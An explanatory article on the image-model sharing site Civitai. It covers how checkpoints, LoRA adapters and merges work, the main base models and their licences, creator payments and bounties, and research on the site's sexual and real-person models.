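# Civitai and the distribution of open-weight image models

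## What Civitai hosts and how a shared model works

Civitai is a website where people publish, download and run modified versions of AI image models. Justin Maier founded it in 2022, the year Stable Diffusion, the first major image model that anyone could download, came out. The company is based in Boise, Idaho. It had 100,000 registered users by January 2023 and 3 million by that November, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a first funding round of $5.1 million, according to *Stable Diffusion Synthetic Media Hub Civitai Raises $5.1M* (2023). *Andreessen Horowitz Invests in Civitai, Which Profits From Nonconsensual AI Porn*, an article about the same deal on the news site 404 Media, described Civitai as earning money from sexual images of real people.

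The figures for Civitai's audience are old and slightly unclear. *Open-Source-AI-Generated Images* (2024) gives 10 million unique visitors a month for November 2023. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) gives 12 to 13 million for November 2024, but it pairs that number with the 3 million registrations from November 2023, so the visitor figure is probably from 2023 too.

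The library is easier to measure because Civitai lets outside programs read its catalogue. *Open-Source-AI-Generated Images* counted 87,042 models in mid-December 2023. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) counted 232,164 assets published between November 2022 and January 2025, along with some 40.6 million images. By these counts, the library grew to about 2.7 times its size in thirteen months. Of the 56,779 people who had posted anything by December 2023, four in five had posted only images, and the 13% who had posted both images and models supplied 89% of the models.

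Hugging Face, which hosts AI models of every kind, is far larger than Civitai. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February 2026, and Hugging Face (2026) reports 13 million users in 2025. The repositories include language models, speech models and much else, and each may hold many files, so the two libraries cannot be compared item for item. According to Wagner and Cetinic, Civitai specialises in creative image generation and has community features that encourage people to modify models and show the results, while Hugging Face works more as a repository.

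### Checkpoints, adapters and merges

An image model like those on Civitai starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture matching the user's written prompt remains. Its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, determine what it does at each step. Some companies, such as Midjourney, keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the results. Others release open weights, which anyone may download and run under the terms of their licence. Anyone with the file can use the model offline and also change it.

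Civitai is built around modifying models. The model that people start from is the base model, and training it further on new pictures produces a fine-tune. A checkpoint is a file that holds a complete set of weights, whether original or fine-tuned, so it can generate images without another model's weights. A merge is a checkpoint made by combining the weights of existing checkpoints, without any training. For example, each weight in a merge of two checkpoints with the same architecture might be 70% of its value in the first plus 30% of its value in the second. The result often works and blends the characteristics of both.

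An adapter is a much smaller file that changes how a checkpoint behaves and cannot generate anything on its own. Adapters made up 94.04% of the assets that Wagner and Cetinic counted, and checkpoints made up 4.28%. (A second tally in their paper, taken on 19 January 2025, gives 9,948 checkpoints and 221,304 adapters, 912 fewer items in total.) Checkpoints had a larger share at the end of 2023, at 8.0% of the library. LoRAs and their close relatives then made up 84.4%, and embeddings, also known as textual inversions, made up another 5.8%. An embedding adds a new "word" for use in prompts, stored as a learned list of numbers, without changing the image model's weights.

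The *Enums* page of Civitai's developer documentation lists sixteen asset types. They include upscalers, which enlarge a finished picture, and ControlNets, which hold a picture to a given pose or outline. Wildcards are lists of words to insert into prompts, not models.

### How a LoRA changes a model

Most of the work inside an image model is matrix multiplication. A layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W and hands the result on. Ordinary fine-tuning may alter every entry of W. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft devised in 2021 for language models, keeps W frozen and learns a correction to it:

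W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The file stores only B and A. The person training the adapter chooses r, a small number called the rank. The constant α scales the correction. If x has 1,024 entries and r is 16, multiplying by A reduces the 1,024 numbers to 16, and multiplying by B expands those 16 back to 1,024. In that layer, the adapter can therefore respond to only 16 features of the input and push the output in only 16 directions. The method assumes that a drawing style or a character's face needs few directions. The size of Civitai's library suggests that this assumption usually holds.

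A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix has 1,048,576 entries. At rank 16, A and B together have 32,768, about 3% as many. At two bytes per number, they take up 64 kilobytes instead of 2 megabytes. A real adapter does this for many layers. *MORE* (2026) experiments with rank-32 adapters that add a product BA to each of 342 layers of the base model FLUX.1-dev. A LoRA of the same rank for SDXL, an older base model from the makers of Stable Diffusion, takes up roughly 200 megabytes, while the full checkpoint takes up nearly 7 gigabytes. A hobbyist can therefore keep hundreds of adapters and only a handful of checkpoints.

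Training is cheap for the same reason, since the computer has to work out and store updates only for B and A. Civitai's *SDXL & SD1 LoRA training* lists a default run of 2,000 training steps at 500 Buzz, the site's virtual currency. This covers 0.20 Buzz a step and 10 Buzz for each of ten saved versions. Ghosh and colleagues give a rate of 1,000 Buzz to the dollar, so the run costs 50 cents, plus a small charge for sample pictures. It takes between 5 and 15 minutes. Training a LoRA for the newer and larger Flux.1 costs four times as much, 2,000 Buzz, according to Civitai's *Flux 1 LoRA training*. People can also train LoRAs without Civitai. CTPwiki's *LoRA*, an entry in a wiki hosted at Aarhus University, reports that a Mac with an M3 chip can produce one in 30 minutes. Its example is a LoRA trained on pictures of mezzanines, which the wiki tested with the prompt "Student apartment in Budapest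 with mezzanine".

Because the correction stays separate from W, the user can also adjust its strength, which is another number that the software multiplies BA by. A strength of 0 leaves the original checkpoint unchanged, and a strength of 1 applies the adapter as its maker trained it. For Anima, a family of models for anime pictures, Civitai gives 0.6 to 1.0 as the usual range for style adapters and says that character adapters often go higher.

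Several adapters can act at once. The software simply adds their corrections:

W′ = W + s₁(α₁/r₁)B₁A₁ + s₂(α₂/r₂)B₂A₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the two strengths. One adapter might supply a watercolour style and the other a cartoon robot. The trouble is that nobody trained this sum. Each maker tuned an adapter on the assumption that the rest of the model would stay as it was. *LoRAtorio* (2025) reports a rapid deterioration in results when several are loaded together, and *NP-LoRA* (2025) offers an explanation: adapters trained in the same model may push along some of the same directions, and where they do, one can drown out the other.

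*LILAC* (2026) measures this overlap on a scale where 0 means that two adapters share no directions. Separately trained adapters for different people scored 0.106 on average, 5.3 times the 0.020 scored by random adapters of the same dimensions. This makes sense if every adapter for a person has to adjust the parts of the model that deal with faces. The overlap is still small in absolute terms, and adapters for subjects less alike than two faces may well overlap less.

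Besides sharing directions, LoRAs can interfere with each other because each one changes the weights for the whole picture. With two character adapters loaded, every patch of the image receives both identities. *MORE* argues that no way of combining the weights can fix this; the software has to restrict each adapter to its own region. This is less of a problem for style adapters, since a style is meant to cover the whole picture.

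### One style LoRA from upload to use

A printmaker who wants other people to be able to make pictures in the style of their linocuts might photograph thirty of them and train a LoRA on SDXL, at home or through Civitai. The printmaker also picks a trigger word, an invented term such as "lnct" that goes with every training picture. Civitai recommends one for style and character adapters. Training ties the word to the style, so including it in a prompt produces the style more reliably. The correction BA still applies to every picture made while the adapter is loaded, with or without the word.

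A training run saves several versions at different points in training. The late ones may have begun to memorise the thirty prints, in which case Civitai advises training for fewer steps or at a lower rank. The printmaker compares sample pictures, keeps the best version and creates a page for it on Civitai with a title, description, tags and the trigger word.

The page also needs a base-model label, because B and A fit only matrices of the shape they were trained for. An SDXL adapter will not work on Stable Diffusion 1.5 or Flux. According to Civitai, it will work on any SDXL checkpoint, including fine-tunes the printmaker has never seen, because those share the architecture and most of what the original SDXL learned. The results may look better on some checkpoints than on others.

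A sample image on Civitai can include the prompt, checkpoint, adapters and settings that produced it. The settings include the number of denoising steps and the seed, which fixes the random noise that the model starts from. Another user with the same files, prompt and settings should get very nearly the same picture, and can then change one thing at a time.

A visitor who likes the linocuts can use the adapter in two ways. One is to download it and load it next to an SDXL checkpoint in a free program such as ComfyUI or Stable Diffusion WebUI. In Stable Diffusion WebUI, the tutorial site Aituts explains, the user types the file's name and a strength into the prompt, along with the adapter's trigger word if it has one. After downloading the adapter, the visitor needs nothing more from Civitai. The other way is to use the on-site generator, Civitai's paid service for running models on its own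 or its partners' computers. The visitor picks the adapter from a menu, sets the strength and pays in Buzz. By Civitai's formula, one picture made with Anima at the default settings costs 9.6 Buzz, or about one US cent. Either way, the visitor can post the result and leave a review on the printmaker's page.

### Storage, search, reviews, training and generation

Civitai thus provides several services around a single file, and its power over that file varies a good deal from one to the next.

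Civitai can refuse to store a model or remove one it already hosts. According to its developer documentation, a model that moderators archive loses its files and download link, and one they take down also loses its images. Neither measure removes copies on people's own disks. Judging what to remove is also hard, because B and A are just numbers and a moderator cannot tell from them what style or face the model produces. According to *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026), hosts still rely heavily on the uploader's description, tags, trigger words and sample images. Exact copies are easier to deal with. In its weekly update of 23 October 2026, preserved in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), Civitai announced that it would refuse any file already live on another creator's model.

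Civitai has weaker control through search, where it decides what people find first. The same update put Civitai's official checkpoints at the top when a user sorts by "Hot" and filters by base model. Anyone with the link can still get a low-ranked adapter. Civitai has even less control over reviews, because users judge the models, although it designs the page and can delete comments.

In November 2023, Civitai opened a service that trains LoRAs for people without a graphics card of their own, described in its guide *Using Civitai - The On-Site LoRA Trainer* (2023). Customers have to hand over their training pictures, and Civitai can reject the dataset before the adapter exists. Runpod, a company that rents out computing power, quotes a Civitai engineer as saying that users trained 868,069 LoRAs on Runpod's machines in one month. That is nearly four times the number of adapters in Civitai's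 whole public library in January 2025. The figure comes from an undated advertisement and might count several saved versions of one adapter, but even a fraction of it would mean that most of the LoRAs people train through Civitai never appear on the site.

Civitai has the most control over generation, because every prompt and finished picture passes through its systems. It can block a request, charge for it or withdraw a model from everyone at once. But the generator offers closed models alongside the open ones, and for those Civitai depends on other companies. According to Releasebot's copy of the changelog, Civitai dropped OpenAI's video model Sora 2 in October 2026 after OpenAI shut down the connection through which Civitai had been offering it.

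## How Stable Diffusion, Pony, Illustrious and Flux each gathered their own add-ons

Because an adapter depends on its base model, Civitai has in effect a separate library for each base. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) collected about 242,000 LoRAs from the site for *ImageGem* and found 37 base models among them. Four of those bases accounted for 93% of the LoRAs.

The table lists the most important base models. Pony, Illustrious and NoobAI are fine-tunes of SDXL and are the same size as it. *Image Generation Models* (2026) gives the sizes of the Stable Diffusion models, and *Illustrious* (Park, Koh and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of Flux.1. *DynEval* (2026) gives the release months of SDXL and Flux.1.

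| Base model | Maker | Released | Weights in the image network | Memory at two bytes per weight | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Runway | October 2022 | 860 million | 1.7 GB | CreativeML OpenRAIL-M |
| SDXL 1.0 | Stability AI | July 2023 | 2.6 billion | 5.2 GB | CreativeML OpenRAIL++-M |
| Pony Diffusion V6 XL | PurpleSmartAI | by mid-2024 | 2.6 billion | 5.2 GB | Fair AI Public License, modified |
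| Illustrious v0.1 | Onoma AI | September 2024 | 2.6 billion | 5.2 GB | Fair AI Public License |
| NoobAI-XL 1.0 | Laxhar Lab | late 2024 | 2.6 billion | 5.2 GB | Fair AI Public License |
| Flux.1 | Black Forest Labs | August 2024 | 12 billion | 24 GB | Apache 2 for the "schnell" version only |

Memory matters because a graphics card normally has to hold a model's weights while generating an image. Stable Diffusion 1.5 fits on a modest gaming card, but Flux.1 would fill a 24-gigabyte card and leave no room for the text encoders, the parts that turn a prompt into numbers. Compressed copies use less memory. For example, SceneWorks' *illustrious-xl-v1-mlx* stores most of Illustrious's weights in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16. At 4 bits, Flux.1's image network would need about 6 gigabytes.

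### Three general-purpose bases

Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face in 2022, in the repository *stable-diffusion-v1-5*. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, the model's developers trained an earlier version for another 595,000 steps at 512 by 512 pixels. The training images came from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images that a scoring program had rated as attractive.

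Stable Diffusion 1.5 could draw a bit of everything, and users specialised it. Two of the best-known fine-tunes are Realistic Vision, for photographic portraits, and DreamShaper. *LoRAShield* (2025) puts their downloads from Civitai at 1.6 million and 1.2 million. Adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are smaller than those for SDXL. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) gives about 25 megabytes for one of rank 32, an eighth of the SDXL figure. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters in the *LoRASpace* (2026) test set cover characters, clothing, styles, backgrounds, objects, poses and facial expressions, and two more only add fine detail. For SDXL, the test set also covers lighting and materials.

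SDXL generates images at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, four times as many pixels as its predecessor, and processes the prompt with two text encoders instead of one. Its training data are less well known. Park and colleagues name LAION as the source for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but list no dataset for SDXL.

Flux.1 has a different design, built entirely from transformer blocks, and one of its text encoders is T5, which handles full sentences better. Its community adapters cover much the same subjects and styles as the older ones. *LoRAtorio* took all its Flux adapters from Civitai, including a video-game sorceress, a Star Wars uniform and an engraving style. When it combined several adapters, the Stable Diffusion images more often had extra limbs or duplicate characters, while the Flux failures were mostly mixed-up concepts.

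### Pony, Illustrious and the use of tags

Pony Diffusion began as a model for drawing My Little Pony characters and grew to cover cartoons, anime and animal characters. Its sixth version is an SDXL fine-tune. AstraliteHeart founded PurpleSmartAI, the company behind the model, and in *Towards Pony Diffusion V7* describes cutting a collection of about 10 million pictures to the best 2.6 million. According to PurpleSmartAI's *Pony Diffusion V6*, the final set had roughly equal shares of anime, cartoon, furry and pony pictures, and equal shares of safe, questionable and explicit ones. About half the pictures had detailed written captions.

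The training pictures also carried tags, including a score from "score_0" to "score_9" assigned by a program that rated each picture according to the founder's taste. A user who types "score_9" is therefore asking for something like the highest-rated pictures. Because of a training mistake that PurpleSmartAI found too late, V6 works best with a string of six such tags, from "score_9" down to "score_4_up", which became the standard opening for its prompts.

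Illustrious relies on tags even more. Its main source is Danbooru, a website whose users have labelled more than 8 million anime pictures by character, clothing, pose, artist and much else. Onoma AI, the company that made Illustrious, therefore got a large set of consistent labels without writing any itself. Users also got a shared vocabulary, because they can prompt Illustrious with Danbooru's tags. Adapter makers who tag their training pictures the same way can rely on the base model for poses and clothes, so the adapter only has to learn the new character or style.

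Relying on tags caused problems for early Illustrious. Park and colleagues found that it confused the two meanings of "doctor", which is both a profession and the name of a character. It could draw "stained glass" but had trouble with "covering wound with left hand", because too few training pictures showed anything so specific. It also handled long sentences badly.

The two makers disagreed about whether to keep artists' names in the training labels. PurpleSmartAI removed them from Pony's labels so that users could not call up a living artist's style by name. Park and colleagues argue for keeping them, because a model without names still uses the artists' work but doesn't credit them. Removing the names affected which add-ons Pony gathered. AstraliteHeart acknowledged that V6 offered too little control over style, and cited the popularity of one user's collection of style LoRAs as proof.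 Some of those LoRAs reproduced the styles of particular artists, so adapters again let users imitate artists whose names PurpleSmartAI had removed from the base model's labels.

Many people have fine-tuned SDXL, but few of their models became bases for others, probably in large part because of how much training each received. Park and colleagues list Kohaku XL Zeta, another anime fine-tune, with 8.4 million pictures, more than the 7.5 million used for Illustrious v0.1. But Kohaku was trained for 16,548 steps of 128 pictures, and Illustrious for 781,250 steps of 192. Counting repeats, Illustrious was trained on 150 million pictures, about seventy times as many as Kohaku. After that much training, a model can draw thousands of characters that SDXL can't, which makes it a better starting point for anime adapters. It also differs so much from SDXL that it needs its own adapters.

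Developers soon built new models on Illustrious. Laxhar Lab made NoobAI by training Illustrious further on all of Danbooru and on e621, a similar site for furry art, according to the model's card, *New Image Generation Model*. ChenkinNoob is a fine-tune of NoobAI with Danbooru pictures up to 23 November 2025, so it is at least three rounds of fine-tuning away from SDXL. There may be a fourth round, because Park and colleagues give SDXL 1.0 as the starting point of Illustrious, but PromptLayer's *Illustrious-xl-early-release-v0* gives Kohaku XL Beta 5, itself a fine-tune of SDXL.

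### Which adapters work on which checkpoints

Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Flux.1 cannot share adapters because their networks have different layouts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has one transformer block at each of four levels, while SDXL has three levels with zero, two and ten blocks. The matrices that take in the prompt are also wider in SDXL because it has a second text encoder.

Between SDXL, Pony and Illustrious, every matrix matches and any adapter will load. How well it works depends on how far the weights have drifted. Let W be a matrix in SDXL and D the change that Pony's training made to it. An adapter trained on SDXL and loaded into Pony gives

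W′ = W + D + BA

with B and A chosen as if D were zero. The earlier layers have changed too, so the numbers that reach A no longer mean quite what they meant in SDXL. In a lightly trained fine-tune D is small, and the adapter works almost as before. In Pony D is large.

Adapters may do even worse when they move between two fine-tunes. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Witness Overlap* that separate fine-tunes of one model tend to push its weights in nearly unrelated directions, though most of their checkpoints were language models and 20 were diffusion models. If Pony and Illustrious had each moved the same distance from SDXL, at right angles to each other, they would be √2, or about 1.4, times as far from each other as from SDXL. Distance between weights is only a rough guide to behaviour, but it suggests that a Pony adapter would fit Illustrious worse than a plain SDXL adapter does.

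Civitai ran into this problem itself in September 2026. Its new training service, Training Studio, had been training Pony and Illustrious adapters on plain SDXL, according to Releasebot's copy of the 25 September changelog. Because all the matrices matched, nothing would have stopped the training or kept the finished file from loading, but the customer would have received an adapter fitted to the wrong weights. Civitai corrected this, but a month later it had to fix a related bug that made the service use SDXL again when customers continued training a Pony or Illustrious adapter.

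Add-ons do not always work across models with similar weights, as one version of NoobAI shows. Most SDXL models estimate the noise in a picture. This version uses "v-prediction", which estimates a mixture of the noise and the picture, so the same output numbers mean something different. Laxhar Lab's *noobai XL Vpred 1.0* refers adapter makers to a separate training guide. The lab also began training new ControlNets for NoobAI, starting with three.

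### Whether add-ons keep an old base in use

In Guo and colleagues' count of LoRAs on Civitai, which covers September 2023 to January 2025, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most common base, with 41%. Pony had 31%, SDXL 12% and Flux.1 9%. Pony uses SDXL's architecture, though, and together the two had 43%. A count of everything on the site also favours old bases, because their adapters stay there after people stop making new ones. The count therefore seems to give only limited support to a common explanation for Stable Diffusion 1.5's long life, which is that anyone who switches to a new base has to leave a collection of adapters behind.

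Downloads are better evidence of current use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* examined Hugging Face downloads from August 2024 to August 2025, counting only models uploaded within the previous year. Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranked second, with 2.4% of downloads. It qualified because others had re-uploaded it after Runway's repository went out of service. Some of those downloads may come from software that fetches the model automatically, although the study counts each user at most once a day per model.

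Newer counts look quite different. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) covers 23,947 models collected from eight sharing sites up to 31 May 2026. Illustrious was the most common base, with 7,917 models, followed by the first two generations of Stable Diffusion with 4,812 and Pony with 4,779. The sample contains only models that offer something the sites forbid or restrict, mostly sexual content, so it favours bases that are good at producing such content. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), a study of how to recognise adapters for making child sexual abuse material, also surveyed 63,288 image LoRAs of all kinds on a large hosting site that it does not name. Flux accounted for 68.7%, SDXL and its fine-tunes 18.5%, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 4.0%.

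These samples are too different to form a trend, but they count against the strong version of the claim. Pony had a large stock of adapters when Illustrious appeared, and Illustrious accounted for at most 7% of the LoRAs that Guo and colleagues collected. Sixteen months later, it was well ahead of Pony in Wang and colleagues' sample. Pony's adapters did not keep users from switching, though switching was easy in other ways, since Illustrious ran in the same programs on the same graphics cards and also accepted tags as prompts. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the counts don't show how much of its continued use was due to old adapters and how much to its ability to run on cheap hardware. Civitai still offered training for it in November 2026, four years after its release.

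PurpleSmartAI gave up its own stock of add-ons when it changed Pony's base model to AuraFlow for V7, because V6 adapters do not fit the new model. In *Towards Pony Diffusion V7, going with the flow*, AstraliteHeart chose AuraFlow, an open model from a small team, over Flux.1 and SDXL. AuraFlow had the permissive Apache 2 licence. The only Flux.1 version with that licence was distilled, meaning its makers had trained it to imitate a slower model in fewer steps, and nobody had yet fine-tuned a distilled model on Pony's scale.

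The new version was also harder to control. The model card, *Pony V7*, reports that the model handles prompts with several characters better, but that score tags have a weaker effect and faces come out poorly in some styles. In *Long path to V7 and beyond*, AstraliteHeart says the word "portrait" forces a photographic look whatever style the user asks for. A good supply of style LoRAs might have made up for this, as it had with V6.

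By late 2026 Civitai supported many newer bases. Its training service covered Anima, Krea 2 and Chroma, and its on-site generator also ran Flux.2 and Flux.3 Klein. Chroma is based on Flux, and AstraliteHeart recommends it to anyone who has wondered "what if Pony but Flux?" New bases can now gather add-ons quickly. Anima had more than a thousand LoCons, which are similar to LoRAs, by August 2026. fal's *Krea 2 Style LoRAs* contains 1,503 adapters by a single author, many of them trained on only five to ten pictures. Some newer models also reduce the need for adapters. Flux.3 Klein, for example, accepts up to ten reference pictures along with the prompt. Users have less reason to stay with an older base for its add-ons when many of them are this easy to replace, although someone still needs the training pictures.

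### How licences pass from a base to its derivatives

A fine-tune is an altered version of its base model's weights, and the base's licence usually sets conditions for it. SDXL's licence allows commercial use but forbids certain harmful uses. Pony's is stricter and forbids running the model, or any derivative or merge of it, on a website or app that makes money in any way. PurpleSmartAI's *Pony Diffusion V6 XL* makes an exception for Civitai and Hugging Face. A competitor that wanted to charge for pictures from a merge containing Pony would have to ask PurpleSmartAI for permission, even if someone else had made the merge.

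A model's new licence may not apply to models already derived from an earlier version. Onoma AI released its early version of Illustrious under the Fair AI Public License, which requires modified versions to stay open. According to SceneWorks, version 1.0 has SDXL's more permissive licence. But NoobAI's v-prediction model derives from the early version and inherits its terms, and Laxhar Lab added some of its own. ChenkinNoob also kept the Fair AI licence.

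In July 2025, Stability AI banned sexually explicit uses of its models. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) lists the affected models, which include Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 and SDXL Turbo. Civitai withdrew them from its generator, along with 563 adapters, merges and other derivatives, though people could still download the derivatives. It also removed fewer than 6,000 images rated R or higher. Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and SDXL's derivatives were exempt. Civitai did not explain why, but the likely reason is that Stability AI could not change SDXL's older licence after release, while the terms of its newer models refer to its current policy. If the ban had covered SDXL, it would also have covered Pony, Illustrious and NoobAI. Guo and colleagues counted about 104,000 LoRAs for SDXL and Pony alone.

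Civitai has since built such conditions into its software. Since October 2026, the generator on civitai.red, Civitai's site for mature content, has put an "SFW only" badge on base models whose licences rule out mature content, and on the adapters that use them. Until August 2026, a model's page showed a working button to run it on Civitai even if its creator had withheld permission. For some base models, the button appeared beside a notice that the licence forbade running the model there.

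Terms can also depend on where a model runs. The licence for MiniMax H3, a video model, excludes some territories. According to Civitai's notice, this applies only to downloaded weights, so people in those territories may still generate videos or train adapters with H3 on Civitai. Civitai now shows the terms for hosted use and downloaded weights side by side, and asks creators to confirm that they had the right to train and share an H3 model before they publish it.

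### Research on community models

Researchers use these models because thousands of variants of one base are hard to find elsewhere. In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) worked with an existing set of 64,974 LoRAs for Realistic Vision, the fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each LoRA reproduces one artificial face, and because they all modify the same weights, they can be meaningfully compared number by number. The researchers trained a network on part of the set to compress an adapter into a code and turn the code back into an adapter. Shifting the code in one direction made a person gradually go bald while the rest of the face stayed the same. The same edit worked on the raw weights, without the code. However, random changes to the raw weights eventually turned faces into meaningless texture, while similar changes to the code left them distorted but recognisable.

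To study taste, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pairs of better and worse Civitai pictures from their collection, and did the same with Pick-a-Pic, an older dataset of people's choices between images. The Civitai pictures gave better results for cars, dogs and scenery, although the scenery matched its prompts less well than the unmodified model's did. Guo and colleagues also looked for directions in LoRA weights that would move an adapter towards one user's preferences.

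Yuan and colleagues developed a method that could help hosts detect whether an adapter can draw a particular character or celebrity that its description does not mention. The method gives the adapted model and its base the same noisy pictures of the subject and compares how well each removes the noise. It needs no trigger word and generates no images. On 320 models they trained and 690 from Civitai, it was right more than 90% of the time and worked 18 to 40 times faster than earlier methods. It needs the correct base for comparison, so a wrong base-model label on an adapter's page could make the result unreliable.

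## What users request, reward and make

Most models on Civitai are for drawing fictional characters. In *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used tags to sort the 87,042 models on the site in December 2023 into themes. ChatGPT proposed the themes, and two of the researchers corrected them. A model could have several themes. Tags for fictional characters and entertainment appeared on 65% of the models, tags for human attributes on 54% and tags for artistic styles on 35%. More than 58% of people with at least three models had made none with a sexual or real-person theme. A year later, Wagner and Cetinic found the tag "character" on half of all models and "anime" on about a third.

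The most popular adapters are often general tools. Wagner and Cetinic list the thirty with the most downloads in January 2025. Judging by their names and tags, ten are embeddings for avoiding common faults, such as malformed hands. The most popular of these, EasyNegative, had 594,253 downloads. Three more adjust the amount of detail, one darkens scenes and strengthens contrast, and five supply styles, including manga line drawing and Chinese painting. Six are plainly sexual. People mostly use ControlNets for poses. In October 2026, Civitai added one called SDPose to its generator that can detect the poses of anime characters, according to Releasebot's copy of the changelog.

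The images people post are less varied. Wagner and Cetinic used software to estimate age and gender in a sample of 40,636 images and found 6.24 women for every man. The average estimated age was 24 for women and 31 for men, though such software is unreliable on cartoon faces.

Users sometimes get sexual content they did not ask for. Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded checkpoints the one-word prompts "woman" and "man", with the same starting noise. The women came out mostly nude and the men mostly in professional clothes. The test was small, but their analysis of training data suggests one reason for the result. Many adapter makers label their pictures with programs whose vocabulary comes from Danbooru, which has many sexual tags. Of the popular models whose training labels the researchers could read, about half had at least one sexual tag.

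### How creators earn Buzz and attention

Buzz began as a way to tip creators. Civitai then let some of them exchange 1,000 Buzz for 70 cents, a dollar less a 30% fee, according to its post on the history of creator pay.

Creators also earn when other people use their models in the on-site generator. Civitai's *Creator Compensation* promised them 25% of all Buzz spent there. Users can add a tip, which is another 25% by default. Suppose people make 1,000 pictures with the printmaker's linocut adapter, at 10 Buzz each. Without tips, the makers of the adapter and the checkpoint share 2,500 Buzz, worth $1.75 at the old exchange rate. They earn nothing from this scheme when people download the adapter and run it at home, so it rewards creators whose users generate images on Civitai.

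Civitai later replaced the fixed exchange rate with a monthly pool of money. Creators who are eligible and have a paid membership "bank" their Buzz, and each receives

payout = pool × (own banked Buzz ÷ all banked Buzz)

Civitai's *Introducing the New Creator Program* gives the example of a creator who has 2% of the banked Buzz and receives $700 from a pool of $35,000. Each unit of Buzz is worth less when other creators bank more, so a creator can't know in advance how much a month's Buzz will earn, although Civitai knows its total cost.

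The rules changed again in 2026, according to Releasebot's copy of the changelog. Since 1 November, Buzz that creators earn from other people's generations no longer counts towards banking, although Civitai still pays it. Buzz from another user counts only if it exceeds what the creator sent that user, so two users can't raise their shares by passing Buzz back and forth.

Creators can also set their own prices. The maker of a fine-tune can charge a licensing fee for each picture that others generate with it. In August 2026 Civitai replaced its tiered caps on these fees with a single cap. On 20 November it opened Creator Services, where users can commission work such as a LoRA or a music video. Civitai holds the customer's Buzz until the customer accepts the work, then releases it to the creator 48 hours later. So far it charges no fee for this.

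Civitai rewards users with Blue Buzz for taking part in the site. In October 2025, it limited Blue Buzz to generating worksafe pictures and required Yellow Buzz for mature pictures on the main site (*Civitai Green Gets an Upgrade*, 2025).

Civitai also rewards people with status. It has leaderboards and, since October 2026, a nine-tier Creator Score based on a person's models, images, articles and followers. In contests called crucibles, users vote on pairs of entries, and the winners share the entry fees and anything the host has added. Wagner and Cetinic argue that such rewards favour whatever attracts the most attention, and point out that Civitai had a leaderboard for makers of celebrity models.

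Wei and colleagues found that mature models had on average 3.3 times as many downloads as other models, 3.2 times as many favourites and 1.9 times as much Buzz in tips. But the tips were tiny. According to a draft of their paper, the average mature model had received 70 Buzz (about 7 cents) and the average other model 37 Buzz (about 4 cents). If these rewards influenced what people made, popularity therefore probably mattered more than tips.

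The same researchers examined who follows whom. The median creator with at least three mature or real-person models had 1.5 times as many followers as creators without them. For images, the ratio was six. Creators of such models also had 2.6 times the median betweenness, which measures how often someone lies on the shortest path between two other users. But the two groups differed by less than 1% on PageRank, which gives more weight to well-connected followers. Some of the gap in followers may reflect how much people publish, since anyone with three mature models has published at least three models.

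### What people ask for in bounties

Bounties show demand more directly, because users have to describe what they want and offer Buzz for it. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties from 15 October 2023 to 30 January 2025. About 62% asked for a LoRA and 30% for images. A LoRA is a tool for making many pictures, and people other than the requester may end up using it. Five in six bounties had led to an award when the researchers collected them.

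Over the whole period, 43% of bounties had at least one example image rated R or higher. Including requests that asked for mature content only in words raises the share to 48%. Mature requests became more common over time and made up more than half of each week's bounties by September 2024. They were most common among requests for video, at 69%. Fictional characters were the next largest theme after mature content, at 30% of all bounties.

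Mature bounties paid slightly more on average, $6.00 compared with $5.30 for other bounties. The researchers traced a total of about $27,300 in payments, or less than $2,000 a month for the whole site. The true figure is higher because some requesters paid additional people privately.

In 323 bounties, or 7%, the requester wanted the likeness of a real person. Of these, 289 were for women and 31 for men. Actors were by far the largest group. Three requesters said they wanted models of themselves. Another said the pictures showed his wife, but only after other users questioned the request. The site gave the woman no way to confirm that she agreed.

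Civitai's notice for such bounties limited them to worksafe images and non-commercial use, and gave the person a way to request removal. It appeared on 85.6% of the 299 worksafe requests but only 14 of the 24 mature ones (58.3%). All 24 mature requests conflicted with the worksafe rule, whether or not they carried the notice.

Ghosh and colleagues may have undercounted mature requests for real people. They used GPT-4.1 to find them, but the model rejected very explicit images, so for bounties with mature images they gave it only the title and description. It would have missed anyone who appeared only in the images. Only one researcher checked the results, to limit how many people saw the material. In August 2024 Civitai banned bounties for real people altogether, but users continued to post them.

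### How many models reproduce real people

Two studies counted models of real people shortly before Civitai banned them in May 2025. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models of all types that creators had tagged "Celebrity" in data up to December 2024. Wagner and Cetinic found 33,804 adapters that Civitai's records marked as showing a "person of interest", 15.3% of all adapters in January 2025. The counts differ by less than 2%, although they rely on different labels and the second includes only adapters.

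Wei and colleagues give a higher share for December 2023, placing 23.5% of models under the theme "Deepfakes". But that theme's tags include "realism" and "model", which need not refer to a real person. The draft of their paper also compares models by Civitai's own real-person marker, and its averages imply that about 15.5% of models had the marker. The share therefore seems to have changed little during 2024, while the library more than doubled.

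The models that Hawkins and colleagues counted had 14.9 million downloads in total. They came from 2,804 people. About half had uploaded only one model, and one person had uploaded 975. New uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Flux.1 came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December.

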